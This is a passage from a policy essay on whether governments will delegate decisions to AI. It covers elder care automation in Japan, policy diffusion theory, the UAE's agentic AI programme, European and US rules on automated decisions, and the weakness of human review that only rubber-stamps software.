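| Monitoring | Raises an alarm when someone falls or leaves the bed | Software chooses whom to flag, and a carer chooses what to do |
| Paperwork | Drafts notes and care plans | The person who signs them |
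| Conversation | Chats, sings and gives reminders | There is usually no decision to make |
| Amount of care | Estimates how much help someone needs | In Japan, a committee |

Lifting machines reduce the strain on carers' backs without taking over their judgement, and nursing staff welcome them more than robots that bathe, feed or comfort people. Monitoring systems can take over judgement, because if carers stop their rounds and wait for alarms, the software in effect determines who gets a visit at night. Since 2024 Japan has also let some private care homes that use such technology employ 0.9 carers for every three residents instead of one, if they can show that care has not suffered. Many homes employ far more people than the minimum, so this has probably changed little so far, but it shows how technology can weaken a rule that requires human staff.

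The best evidence on paperwork comes from doctors. In a randomised trial in California, published in 2025, one AI note-taking tool cut the time doctors spent writing each note by about a tenth, and another made no clear difference. Carers write shorter notes than doctors do, so they may save less time.

Companion devices have spread ahead of good evidence that they work. South Korean local governments have given more than 10,000 older people, mostly living alone, a talking doll called Hyodol that reminds them to take their medicine and can alert a social worker if they stop moving about. Most studies of the doll are small. New York State has given hundreds of people a talking tabletop device called ElliQ and reported a 95 percent drop in loneliness, but that figure relies on users' own accounts and has no comparison group. A much stronger Australian trial of the Paro robot, with 415 dementia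 patients, found that it improved their mood slightly compared with usual care. A version with its robotic functions switched off did nearly as well, though patients paid less attention to it. Conversation is the one part of care that a foreign company can supply over the internet, as it can medical advice.

Deciding how much care someone gets matters most for delegation, and software has been involved in it for decades. In Japan, municipalities certify what level of care a person needs. Since 2000, a computer has made a first estimate from a long questionnaire. A committee of experts then considers that estimate and a doctor's opinion and makes the decision.

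Plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit accuse the American insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for older patients' nursing home stays. They say that patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten, but that only about 0.2 percent appealed. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In 2025 a judge let part of the case go ahead. If the allegations are true, the right to appeal gave almost no protection to patients who were too ill to use it.

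### Migrants, higher pay and families

Governments can also ease a shortage of carers without robots, by recruiting from abroad. England opened its visa system to care workers in February 2022, and employers recruited more than 200,000 people from abroad over the next three years. This helped reduce vacancies in adult social care from about 165,000 to 111,000. In July 2025, the government closed the route to new recruits from abroad, partly to reduce immigration and partly because employers had exploited many of the migrants.

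Japan has been letting in more foreign carers, and it plans to admit up to about 1.23 million workers across all industries under certain visas by fiscal 2028, according to Unseen Japan. Wright thinks robots could make it easier to employ migrants, because carers need less fluent Japanese when a machine leads the singing or exercises. Eggleston and colleagues found that homes with robots were more likely to employ immigrants, but the robots did not seem to be the cause. Vogt and Koenig describe care homes that combine several remedies, so robots and migrants are not strict alternatives.

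Countries also compete for migrant carers, although care of older people otherwise faces almost no international competition. A nurse from the Philippines can choose between Japan, Germany and several other countries. South Korea may soon want more foreign carers too, since an official body there predicts a substantial shortage by 2028. The Japan Times (2024) reported an estimate that Japan will have almost a million fewer foreign workers in 2040 than its growth target requires, partly because the economies of Vietnam, Myanmar and Cambodia are growing more slowly than expected. Slow growth can reduce migration because people in very poor countries often can't afford to leave. Competition for carers does not push countries to delegate in the way that foreign rivals push an exporter, because a country can respond by paying carers more or making visas easier to get. It has more reason to automate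 only if it does neither or still attracts too few carers.

Japan could afford to pay care workers more, though it would be expensive. They earned 314,000 yen a month in 2025, including bonuses, while the average across all industries was 396,000 yen. Closing that gap for all 2.126 million of them would cost about 2.1 trillion yen a year if they all worked full time. That is 17 percent of the 12.2 trillion yen that Japan spent on care in fiscal 2025, according to *Japan’s Nursing Care Expenditure Reaches Record ¥12 Trillion* (2026). Paying the average wage to the 2.72 million workers needed in 2040 would cost about 4.9 trillion yen a year more than the current workforce is paid, or roughly 0.75 percent of GDP. That is less than the increase in defence spending that Japan announced in 2022.

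There is some evidence that higher pay helps keep care workers in their jobs. In Japan, they earned 29 percent less than average in 2008 and 21 percent less in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share who left their jobs each year fell from 21.6 to 12.4 percent, which is now below the average for all industries, though other things changed too. Japan now seems to have more trouble recruiting carers than keeping them. If so, robots that mainly improve retention would address the smaller problem.

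The raises have to be funded, and the health ministry is considering higher insurance premiums for some older people with incomes of at least 1.2 million yen, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan mulls higher care insurance premiums for some elderly* (2026). Since June 2026, care providers that work on raising productivity have also received a larger supplement for wages, and a separate supplement rewards them for continuing to use robots and software, according to the Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard*. A home that wants to pay its carers more therefore has a reason to buy sensors whether or not the sensors help.

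Family care has a hidden economic cost. More than 100,000 people a year in Japan, most of them women, leave their jobs to look after relatives, according to the newsletter thecaregiverspace. Their departure worsens the country's existing labour shortage.

### Does the shortage force delegation?

A shortage of carers often means less care. Japanese carers are making fewer home visits in cities as well as in remote areas, mainly for lack of staff, according to ARC Watching's *介護事業での人材確保実行策の検討状況* (2025). No machine has taken over these visits. Many providers could probably have afforded some technology if it had been able to do the work, since home-visit care had a profit margin of 11.3 percent in fiscal 2025.

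A good deal of the pressure to automate therefore comes from the Japanese government's refusal of the alternatives, since it sets the fees that limit carers' pay and decides how many migrants may come. But raising the fees and admitting more migrants would not end the shortage. Ageing countries can't all solve their shortages by recruiting from the same few places, and in a shrinking workforce, hiring a carer usually means that another employer loses a worker. The 570,000 extra carers would be about 1 percent of all Japanese workers in 2040, which is manageable, though hospitals and other services will be looking for more people too.

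A staffing rule can also fail because nobody applies for the jobs. Japanese care providers that fall below the required staffing can lose 30 percent of their fees. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reported in March 2026 that some providers had warned this could bankrupt them and had asked for a grace period of three or four months. Like a requirement for human review, a requirement for human carers lasts only if someone provides the money to hire them.

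Keeping people in charge of deciding who gets care requires far fewer staff than providing the care. About 7.2 million people in Japan are certified as needing it. If officials and experts reassessed each of them every two years and spent four hours on each case, the work would take 14.4 million hours a year, or about 8,000 full-time staff. That is less than 0.4 percent of the number of care workers, so even a severe shortage of carers would be a poor reason to hand those decisions to software.

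## Governments copying firms and one another

A shortage of carers gives a government a practical reason to subsidise machines, but governments also adopt technology because other organisations already have it. The managers of a benefits office may see insurers or a neighbouring country's ministry using AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) and decide that their office should use them too.

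### Four ways a policy spreads

Privatisation, free movement of capital and democracy spread across much of the world in the 1980s and 1990s, and social scientists have long argued about why. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) sort the explanations into four mechanisms in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the subject. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Mechanism | Why one government follows another | How it could bring AI into a benefits office |
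|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger state or a lender rewards or punishes it | A lender makes a loan conditional on automating claims |
| Competition | It would otherwise lose investment or exports | Only indirectly, since claimants cannot take their claims abroad |
| Learning | Results elsewhere change its beliefs about what works | Officials see that a neighbour's system makes fewer mistakes |
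| Emulation | Its peers, or experts it respects, treat the policy as the proper thing to do | A minister wants AI agents because modern governments have them |

Of the reasons governments copy policies, only competition requires a rival that could take something from them. Simmons and colleagues point out that competition spreads a policy only if the policy affects where investors put their money or how well exports sell. The effect also has to come fairly soon, because governments rarely give up a policy they like to avoid a distant loss. A tax on profits meets both conditions, while a rule that a person must decide disability claims could meet them only through its effect on taxes.

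Governments can also make the same choice without influencing one another. If AI becomes cheap everywhere, fifty finance ministries may buy it in the same year for that reason alone. Simmons and colleagues treat this as the default explanation, which anyone claiming to have found copying must rule out.

The studies in their collection found different mechanisms for different policies. Developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors when their closest competitors for trade and investment had done so. Competition for investment also seems to have spread America's 1986 corporate tax reform to similar economies. But Chang Kil Lee and David Strang, who studied cuts in public employment in rich countries, found no evidence of coercion and did not think competition was the main cause. Governments had given great weight to evidence that smaller public sectors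 helped the economy and little to evidence that larger ones did. Most economists these governments listened to already favoured cuts.

Lee and Strang's study is the closest of these to the question of delegation because it is about public-sector employment. It suggests that governments can cut staff together even when none of them fears a rival. But it measures only the number of employees, and an office can lose a third of its staff while people still make every decision.

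Learning is the most reassuring of the four mechanisms, but it works only if the evidence is informative. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI agents would reduce errors in her department. A neighbouring government then announces that its agents are a success. If governments announce success 80 percent of the time when a system works and 40 percent of the time when it doesn't, she should raise her estimate to

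(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 46 percent.

If a government would announce success with AI agents just as often whether or not they worked, its announcement should not change a neighbouring minister's mind about them. A minister who buys the agents anyway is emulating her neighbour.

Governments can also adopt a policy formally without changing much in practice. Many countries ratified international treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but ratification led to more welfare spending only in developed countries, according to research by Strang and Chang that Simmons and colleagues cite. Albania may be a similar case. In September 2025, its prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement. The title made headlines around the world, but it was unclear which decisions Diella would make.

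### Why organisations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell found the same kind of copying among organisations within one country. They argue that once organisations in the same line of work form a recognised field, three pressures make them more alike without necessarily making them more efficient. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as its funders. Mimetic pressure leads managers who are unsure what to do to copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, because people with the same training tend to run things the same way.

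*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes a case that helped DiMaggio and Powell form their theory. New York's public television station, WNET, had many small, independent departments. When the Reagan administration cut its funding, consultants advised it to reorganise from the top down, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared such consultants to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because the consultants spread a few models of organisation across the country.

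Public offices often meet several of the conditions under which the theory predicts more copying: their goals are ambiguous, nobody is sure which methods work, and they depend on a single source of money. A benefits office, for example, is supposed to be quick, careful, cheap and kind, and gets its money from one finance ministry. An exporter can see from its sales whether a new system was a mistake, but if the managers of a benefits office can't tell whether AI has made it better, they may settle for having what well-regarded organisations have. These predictions were hypotheses, however, and the theory is better at explaining why organisations become similar than why some stay different for decades.

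### How AI gets from firms into public offices

Governments have copied firms before. From the 1980s, Britain, New Zealand and Australia ran more of their public services like businesses, with performance targets, outside contracts and competition between suppliers. In 1991 the political scientist Christopher Hood named this approach New Public Management, and consultants and international organisations spread it to many other countries. Hood and Ruth Dixon later examined thirty years of these reforms in British central government and found that running costs had risen in real terms and that complaints and legal challenges had increased sharply. Governments had continued the reforms for decades without good evidence that they saved money.

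Governments also adopted fewer reforms than they talked about. Another political scientist, Christopher Pollitt, warned that governments could converge in what they said and decided without converging in what their offices did. Germany's federal ministries, for example, adopted much less of New Public Management than Britain's did. Widespread enthusiasm for AI agents may likewise be weak evidence of whether officials or agents decide claims.

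AI can spread from firms to government offices through **contractors**. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that had cost about A$440,000 and contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used generative AI for part of the work on the report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Officials therefore received advice about automation that was produced partly with AI, although they had not decided to use AI themselves.

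Governments can also adopt a private-sector practice by contracting with firms. American private insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment, while traditional Medicare rarely did. In January 2026, Medicare began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a reason to seek refusals whether or not any foreign health system does the same.

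Recruits from firms bring their working habits into government. In 2025 a software engineer who had founded an online sales company joined the US Department of Veterans Affairs and wrote an AI tool to suggest which contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool read only the beginning of each contract and valued some small contracts at $34 million. People still reviewed the list, but a start-up's way of working had reached a large department in weeks. Such recruits are scarce, though. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5 to 2 percent of private-sector job advertisements in the United States but stayed near 0.25 percent in the public sector, where advertised pay was much lower.

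**Office software** can bring AI into a government agency without a new recruit and with hardly any decision. Google has included its Gemini AI in ordinary business subscriptions since January 2025, and Microsoft gives a basic version of its Copilot chatbot to organisations that already pay for its office programs. An agency that renews its licence for email and spreadsheets can therefore acquire an AI assistant as well. Unlike older software, the assistant arrives unless managers act to keep it out.

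**Near-free offers** remove price as an obstacle. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1. Google then offered its own for 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered eighteen months for 42 cents. The companies were competing for customers mostly within one country. If an agency gave such a chatbot to 20,000 people and the price later rose to $20 per person per month, keeping it would cost $4.8 million a year, and by then staff might find it hard to work without it.

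Subscriptions and cheap chatbots mostly bring in AI that advises or drafts. They don't give AI the authority to decide, but they make a later proposal to grant that authority seem less strange.

Rates of AI use in government and business are hard to compare because a government counts as an adopter if even one of its agencies uses AI. In 2026, nearly all OECD governments had adopted AI (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026, *Governing with agentic AI*), while about a quarter of American businesses reported using it in October. If 40 agencies each had an independent 10 percent chance of using AI, the chance that at least one did would be over 98 percent. Public offices could therefore be using AI less than firms do, even with nearly all governments counted as adopters.

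### Can a slow government govern fast firms?

There is a serious argument that governments should not fall far behind firms in adopting AI. If companies use AI to trade, lobby and design products much faster than before, a regulator with old tools may no longer understand what they are doing. It will also struggle to judge the AI it buys, which gives its suppliers power over it. If it puts off adopting AI until a crisis, it may have to install powerful systems in a hurry, with little testing and few staff who know how they fail.

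Foreign competition can reach a sheltered office indirectly in this way. When rivals abroad push a bank to work faster, its supervisor comes under pressure to keep up. The argument is strongest for agencies that oversee firms, such as financial regulators and tax authorities, and for those that would handle an AI emergency. It is much weaker for an office that decides who gets a disability benefit, because nobody is trying to move faster than that office in the same way.

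A regulator can understand a fast firm without handing decisions over to AI. FINRA, for example, uses software to search and leaves the cases to its staff. Concern about rushed adoption is a good reason to let officials gain experience using AI for drafting, while a law reserves decisions for them. But early use could also make officials want more automation than they can safely manage, and a legislature that permits drafting should expect pressure to permit more.

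### The Emirates' two-year plan

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious programme of any government. In April 2026 it announced it would move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister as saying the agents would be for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government wanted to cut costs, speed up services and be the first in the world to use agents this way on a large scale. It would assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopted the technology.

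In mid-May, after the announcement, officials were still identifying what they would need to reach 50 percent, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. Days later the cabinet approved a programme to train 80,000 federal employees and a first list of services, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reported that the minister in charge said his own ministry was running about 140 AI assistants. He also said that training would count towards promotion, and that the 80,000 employees would be able to match the output of 800,000. No office has shown a tenfold gain across its whole staff.

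Middle East AI News reports that the government presented four working agents in May and in June gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to build their own. By September it had finished surveying its services and was moving on to implementation. In late November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. It also reviewed plans for Mira, an agent through which people will be able to use government services from March 2027 (Gulf News, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). Two days later the government named the first 17 companies to join FedAI (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026), all of which also sell to many other governments.

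About a third of the two years has passed, and the government has published many targets but apparently no figure for the share it has converted. Even 50 percent could mean very different things. A ministry could meet the target by converting the simplest half of its procedures, such as booking appointments and replacing lost cards, without letting AI refuse any request. The government's language has also softened. The November strategy refers to models "supported by" agents, and the programme's policymaking part has the motto "human leads, AI enables".

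Competition may explain some of this. Almost nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, and the country works hard to attract companies and investors, who care how long a licence or visa takes. Its business services are more exposed to international competition than a Norwegian planning office is. That reasoning doesn't extend to internal audit or policy drafting, which the programme also covers. In those areas, the government's repeated wish to be first in the world suggests that it wants prestige. The UAE's government also can't be voted out for going too far, so its choices are poor evidence of what a democracy would do.

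Other governments may copy the programme for agents anyway. In September the cabinet approved a way to offer its AI school curriculum to education ministries worldwide, Dubai Media Office reported. A government that announced its own 50 percent target now would be copying the goal before seeing the results. To learn from the programme, it would need to wait until 2028 and check error rates and appeals. Contact between governments can also spread caution. The officials in the OECD group, who come from several countries, have chosen to study agents together, partly because they think AI is developing faster than the arrangements to keep it safe. They do not expect agents to develop identically in each country.

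### Estonia, Denmark and Germany

Digital government has a longer record than AI agents, and that record shows that rich democracies can remain far apart in adopting it. Estonia has linked its public databases since 2001, and by the end of 2024 its residents could begin a divorce online. Denmark has required most people to receive official letters digitally since 2014. The United Nations' 2024 ranking of digital government placed Denmark first and Estonia second.

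Germany passed a law in 2017 that required its federal, state and local authorities to offer about 575 kinds of service online by the end of 2022. By then, fewer than one in five were available nationwide. Sixteen states and thousands of municipalities were responsible for the services, and many had their own software. A revised law in 2024 set no new general deadline, but it gives people a right to digital access to federal services from 2029.

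In 2024 the ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, estimated that Germany's output would be €96 billion a year higher if its administration were as digital as Denmark's. That is about 2 percent of GDP, the same as the loss from limiting AI by year ten in the invented example of a public administration. The estimate is uncertain, because countries with good digital services tend to differ in other ways, and because a chamber of commerce commissioned the study. But even half that amount would be a large annual loss.

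Most of the loss probably fell on Germans because of decisions Germans had made, rather than because of foreign competition. If every other country had been as slow as Germany, a baker in Cologne would still have spent the same afternoon filling in paper forms, and a family would have waited just as long for its parental allowance. Germany would have avoided only the loss of investment that went abroad because permits were quicker there. That loss matters to German industry, but nobody seems to have separated it from the rest.

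A foreign threat did speed up German offices in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany planned, approved and opened a liquefied gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven in about ten months. Parliament had passed a law that shortened the procedures for approving gas terminals, but officials still made the decisions. The online services missed their deadline in the same month the terminal opened.

Estonia began building its digital state mainly because it was a poor, newly independent country that could not afford a large bureaucracy, rather than because it feared Russia. It does have good reason to fear Russia, and it keeps copies of important state data in Luxembourg so that its government could continue if it lost control of its territory. But Denmark, which had no such threat nearby, digitized its government just as much.

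### A lasting difference or a long delay?

A country that is far behind may simply have started later. New practices often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few holdouts remain. Suppose two countries follow the curve

share adopted = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4(t − m)))

where t is the year and m is the year in which a country reaches 50 percent. If one country is 15 years behind the other, then when the leader reaches 95 percent, the follower is at only about 5 percent. Anyone looking at that moment would think they had chosen different paths. Ten years later the follower is at 72 percent.

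Germany looks much more like a delayed follower than a country on a different path. Several coalition governments wanted to catch up, and in 2025 the country created a ministry for digital affairs. Emulation changed what these governments aimed for long before it changed their offices. Germany's experience shows that a rich democracy can be slow for many years without a foreign rival forcing it to hurry, which supports the first view, that one country can act alone. But Germany never chose to be slow, so its experience doesn't show that a country can keep a limit it has chosen.

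Putting a form online is also different from letting software decide. Since 2017, German law has allowed a fully automated administrative decision only if another law permits it and the official would have had no discretion. This limit would still apply if every German form were online. In Denmark, lawmakers have had to consider since 2018 whether new laws are simple and clear enough for digital administration, which often means leaving less to an official's judgement. If Germany rewrote its benefit rules in the same way, it could let software make many more decisions without repealing the limit.

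Denmark's experience gives governments reason to be careful about copying. In 2015 it shut down a system that automatically collected debts owed to the state, after a review found that the system could pursue debts that were no longer legally valid. Denmark remained one of the world's most digital countries and hired more people to collect debts. Neighbours that copied its online letters did not have to copy its debt collection system, and a government can borrow another's software while keeping its own rules about who decides.

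## Whether democratic limits have lasted

Germany's rule on automated administrative decisions belongs to a European tradition that is almost fifty years old. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing any judgment about a person's conduct on a computer's profile of that person. It also barred public offices and companies from relying on such a profile alone.

France still has the rule for courts, in updated wording, but it loosened the rule for public offices in 2018. An office may now let an algorithm decide a case if it tells the person concerned, uses no sensitive data such as health records, and can explain in detail how the algorithm reached the result. A human must still decide any administrative appeal. France's Constitutional Council reviewed the change and added that an algorithm may not decide alone if it can rewrite its own rules without an official's control. Even without that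 limit, an office probably couldn't use a large language model to decide cases, because it couldn't explain the results in enough detail.

### The European right to a human decision

The European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995. The current version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to a benefits office, because a parliament can pass such a law at any time. National data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each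 country decides whether they can fine public bodies.

Courts have made it harder for an office to escape Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the software proposes. Soon after the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores, Austria's highest administrative court extended it to the country's public job centres, which had planned to sort unemployed people by their estimated chances of finding work, with a caseworker having the last word. The court held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined how the caseworker sorted people. Also in 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber, which had dismissed drivers for alleged fraud, had not shown its human review to be much more than symbolic. In 2025 the EU court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually used, and that giving them a formula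 is not enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward a change to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would replace the article's prohibition with something weaker. The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, apparently agreed, since their first compromise dropped the change to the article's structure (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). A later draft, from negotiations in May (Council of the EU, 2026), restated the right but also covered when a company may call automation "necessary" for a contract that a human could have handled. That question affects banks and insurers more than benefits offices, which usually rely on a law instead of a contract. The member states settled their position on October 21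 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so Article 22 remains in force for now.

Britain kept a copy of Article 22 when it left the EU, and then loosened it. A Conservative government proposed the change but lost the 2024 election before its bill passed, and the Labour government passed a similar bill in 2025. Since February 2026, British organisations can make most of the important decisions about people by software alone, unless the decisions use sensitive data. They must tell the people affected, let them object and provide a human review on request. The government promoted the whole Act as worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years. The new rule applies to benefits offices as well as banks, although benefits offices do not compete with foreign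 ones.

### Judges, therapists and state employees

In 2019, France banned the reuse of judges' and court clerks' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. Violators face up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. A company may still analyse French judgments, but it may not sell a forecast of how a particular judge will rule. The ban restricts what lawyers and companies do rather than what courts may delegate. It does protect judges from one kind of pressure, because software that ranked them by name could make an independent judge look like an outlier. The ban is still in force, and there seem to have been no prominent prosecutions.

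Illinois went further in August 2025 by prohibiting anyone from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as analysing recorded sessions. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 for each offence. At least one therapy app, Ash, complied by blocking users in Illinois, and it showed them a message urging them to write to their legislators. But the law does not clearly cover a general chatbot that never advertises therapy, even if people regularly talk to it about their depression.

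The LOADinG Act, which New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, originally required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems to deliver benefits or make other decisions affecting people's rights. Amendments in early 2025 cut the law back, leaving an inventory of the state's AI systems and other disclosures as its main requirements for agencies. The law still bars agencies from using AI to dismiss staff, reduce their hours or pay, or transfer their existing duties to a machine, and it preserves employees' rights under union contracts.

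Unions have members, lawyers and a grievance procedure, which probably makes the employees' protection easier to enforce than a claimant's right to human review. That protection could also preserve human decisions indirectly, since an agency that has to keep its caseworkers has less reason to hand their decisions to AI. It is less clear how the law treats the duties of caseworkers who have left. If 5 percent of an agency's caseworkers left each year and it replaced none of them, about 40 percent would be gone after ten years without any dismissals.

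### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers many sheltered domains. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps decide who gets public benefits, admits students or marks their exams, assesses evidence for the police, or helps judges interpret the law. The Act does not forbid these uses, but it requires suppliers to manage risks, keep records and design their systems so that a person can override or stop them. Offices that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. National authorities will enforce these duties, though each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

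The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the duties by sixteen months, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Many public authorities will have longer, because those with a system already in use on that date have until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. This gives agencies that want to delay compliance a good reason to buy early. A welfare agency that switches on a system in November 2027 will have almost three years to comply, while one that waits until January 2028 will have to comply at once.

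The regulation attributes the delay to a lack of preparation. Suppliers were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, and member states were to appoint authorities to check compliance. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Enforcing the duties on time would have meant asking schools and courts to buy compliant systems before anyone had settled the details of compliance.

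Competitiveness was nevertheless the reason for the wider package. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) traces it to EU leaders' 2024 call to act on two reports, including one on European competitiveness by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) quotes Draghi's warning that excessive regulation can hold European companies back "compared to other blocs". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo notes that talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness surrounded the vote, but thinks the changes mostly bought time.

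This argument makes some sense for a manufacturer that exports machines containing AI, though much less for a court. The regulation mentions competitiveness only in relation to companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product-safety laws. But the same package covered AI in products and AI in settings such as courts, so a campaign to help exporters also postponed safeguards for benefit claimants, pupils and defendants. Arguments about competition can therefore delay safeguards even where there is little international competition.

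The AI Act binds foreign suppliers as well as European ones, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, and so does the EU's rule on automated lending decisions. So even when Europe's AI suppliers face foreign rivals and their customers don't, those rivals must follow the same rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* warns that looser rules could strengthen foreign technology companies where they already dominate the market.

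The savings were also small. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that changing the timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million a year, or at most about 45 cents per person in the EU. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

Competitiveness cannot be blamed for the whole delay, however. The standards really were late, and lawmakers might have postponed the duties even without Draghi's report. Foreign pressure may also have taken another form. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) reports that business and the US government had opposed Europe's technology rules. A threat from Washington is closer to what Simmons and colleagues call coercion than to competition.

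Lawmakers changed the rules for machinery more fundamentally than those for public offices. They moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the law on machine safety. For benefits, schools, police and courts, they mainly changed the date the rules take effect. They also weakened employers' general duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use, and employers now only have to support such learning. The Commission had wanted to let suppliers skip registration if they judged that a system on the high-risk list was not high-risk. The final law keeps registration but requires fewer details.

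The Act's outright bans stayed on schedule. Bans are harder to postpone because they don't have to wait for technical standards. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited predicting whether someone will commit a crime purely from a personality profile, and most software that infers pupils' emotions. The 2026 amendments added bans, effective December 2, on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the final vote on the amendments as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

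### Washington and the states

American states face a similar threat from their own federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that supporters had linked to the race with China. The moratorium covered far more than the companies in that race, and might well have prevented Illinois from enforcing its therapy law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it after child-safety campaigners and seventeen Republican governors, among others, objected.

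President Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a legislative proposal to override those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Even the proposal he asked for was supposed to leave alone state laws on child safety and on how state governments buy and use AI. New York could therefore keep its rules for its own agencies if Congress adopted such a proposal, but Illinois would have no such assurance.

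Congress does not appear to have passed an override of state AI laws by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, so a bill would have to pass within weeks or win Democratic support. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer newsletter, 2026) says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would need Trump's signature. A federal law that set national standards might still replace stricter state laws.

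### Worried voters

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. People can hold this view and still find AI useful, and 21 percent in the same poll said they had used it, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But Gallup did not mention higher taxes or a longer wait for a benefit decision, which a limit in a sheltered domain is likely to lead to.

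There is less evidence that this concern decides elections. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI in 2026, mainly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These are all much larger issues than rules about who signs a benefit appeal. Even so, Transformer's analysis found that AI did not seem to determine votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

A limit on delegation may therefore depend less on general opinion than on a group that cares a lot about it. Social workers campaigned for the Illinois law, and public employees had an obvious interest in New York's. Such groups can keep a limit in place when most voters aren't paying attention. They may also be better at defending the parts that protect their members than the parts that protect the public, which is roughly what happened in New York.

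### When a person only signs

Repeal and delay happen in public, but a rule can also lose its effect while its text stays the same. This happens most easily when a person approves nearly everything the software proposes.

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Caseworkers could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Some lacked the time, and others feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. If the software had been wrong about 5,000 of 100,000 people, and all 580 of the caseworkers' changes had been correct, 4,420 mistakes would have remained. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abandoned it the next year.

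Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers kept the system's score 95 percent of the time, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation. Officers should keep a score that is right, so the high rate doesn't prove that they are careless. It is more worrying if they keep wrong scores just as often.

There is some evidence that people can catch software errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could see other information about each family and had made these decisions before without a score. A new employee who has only ever worked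 with the software might do worse.

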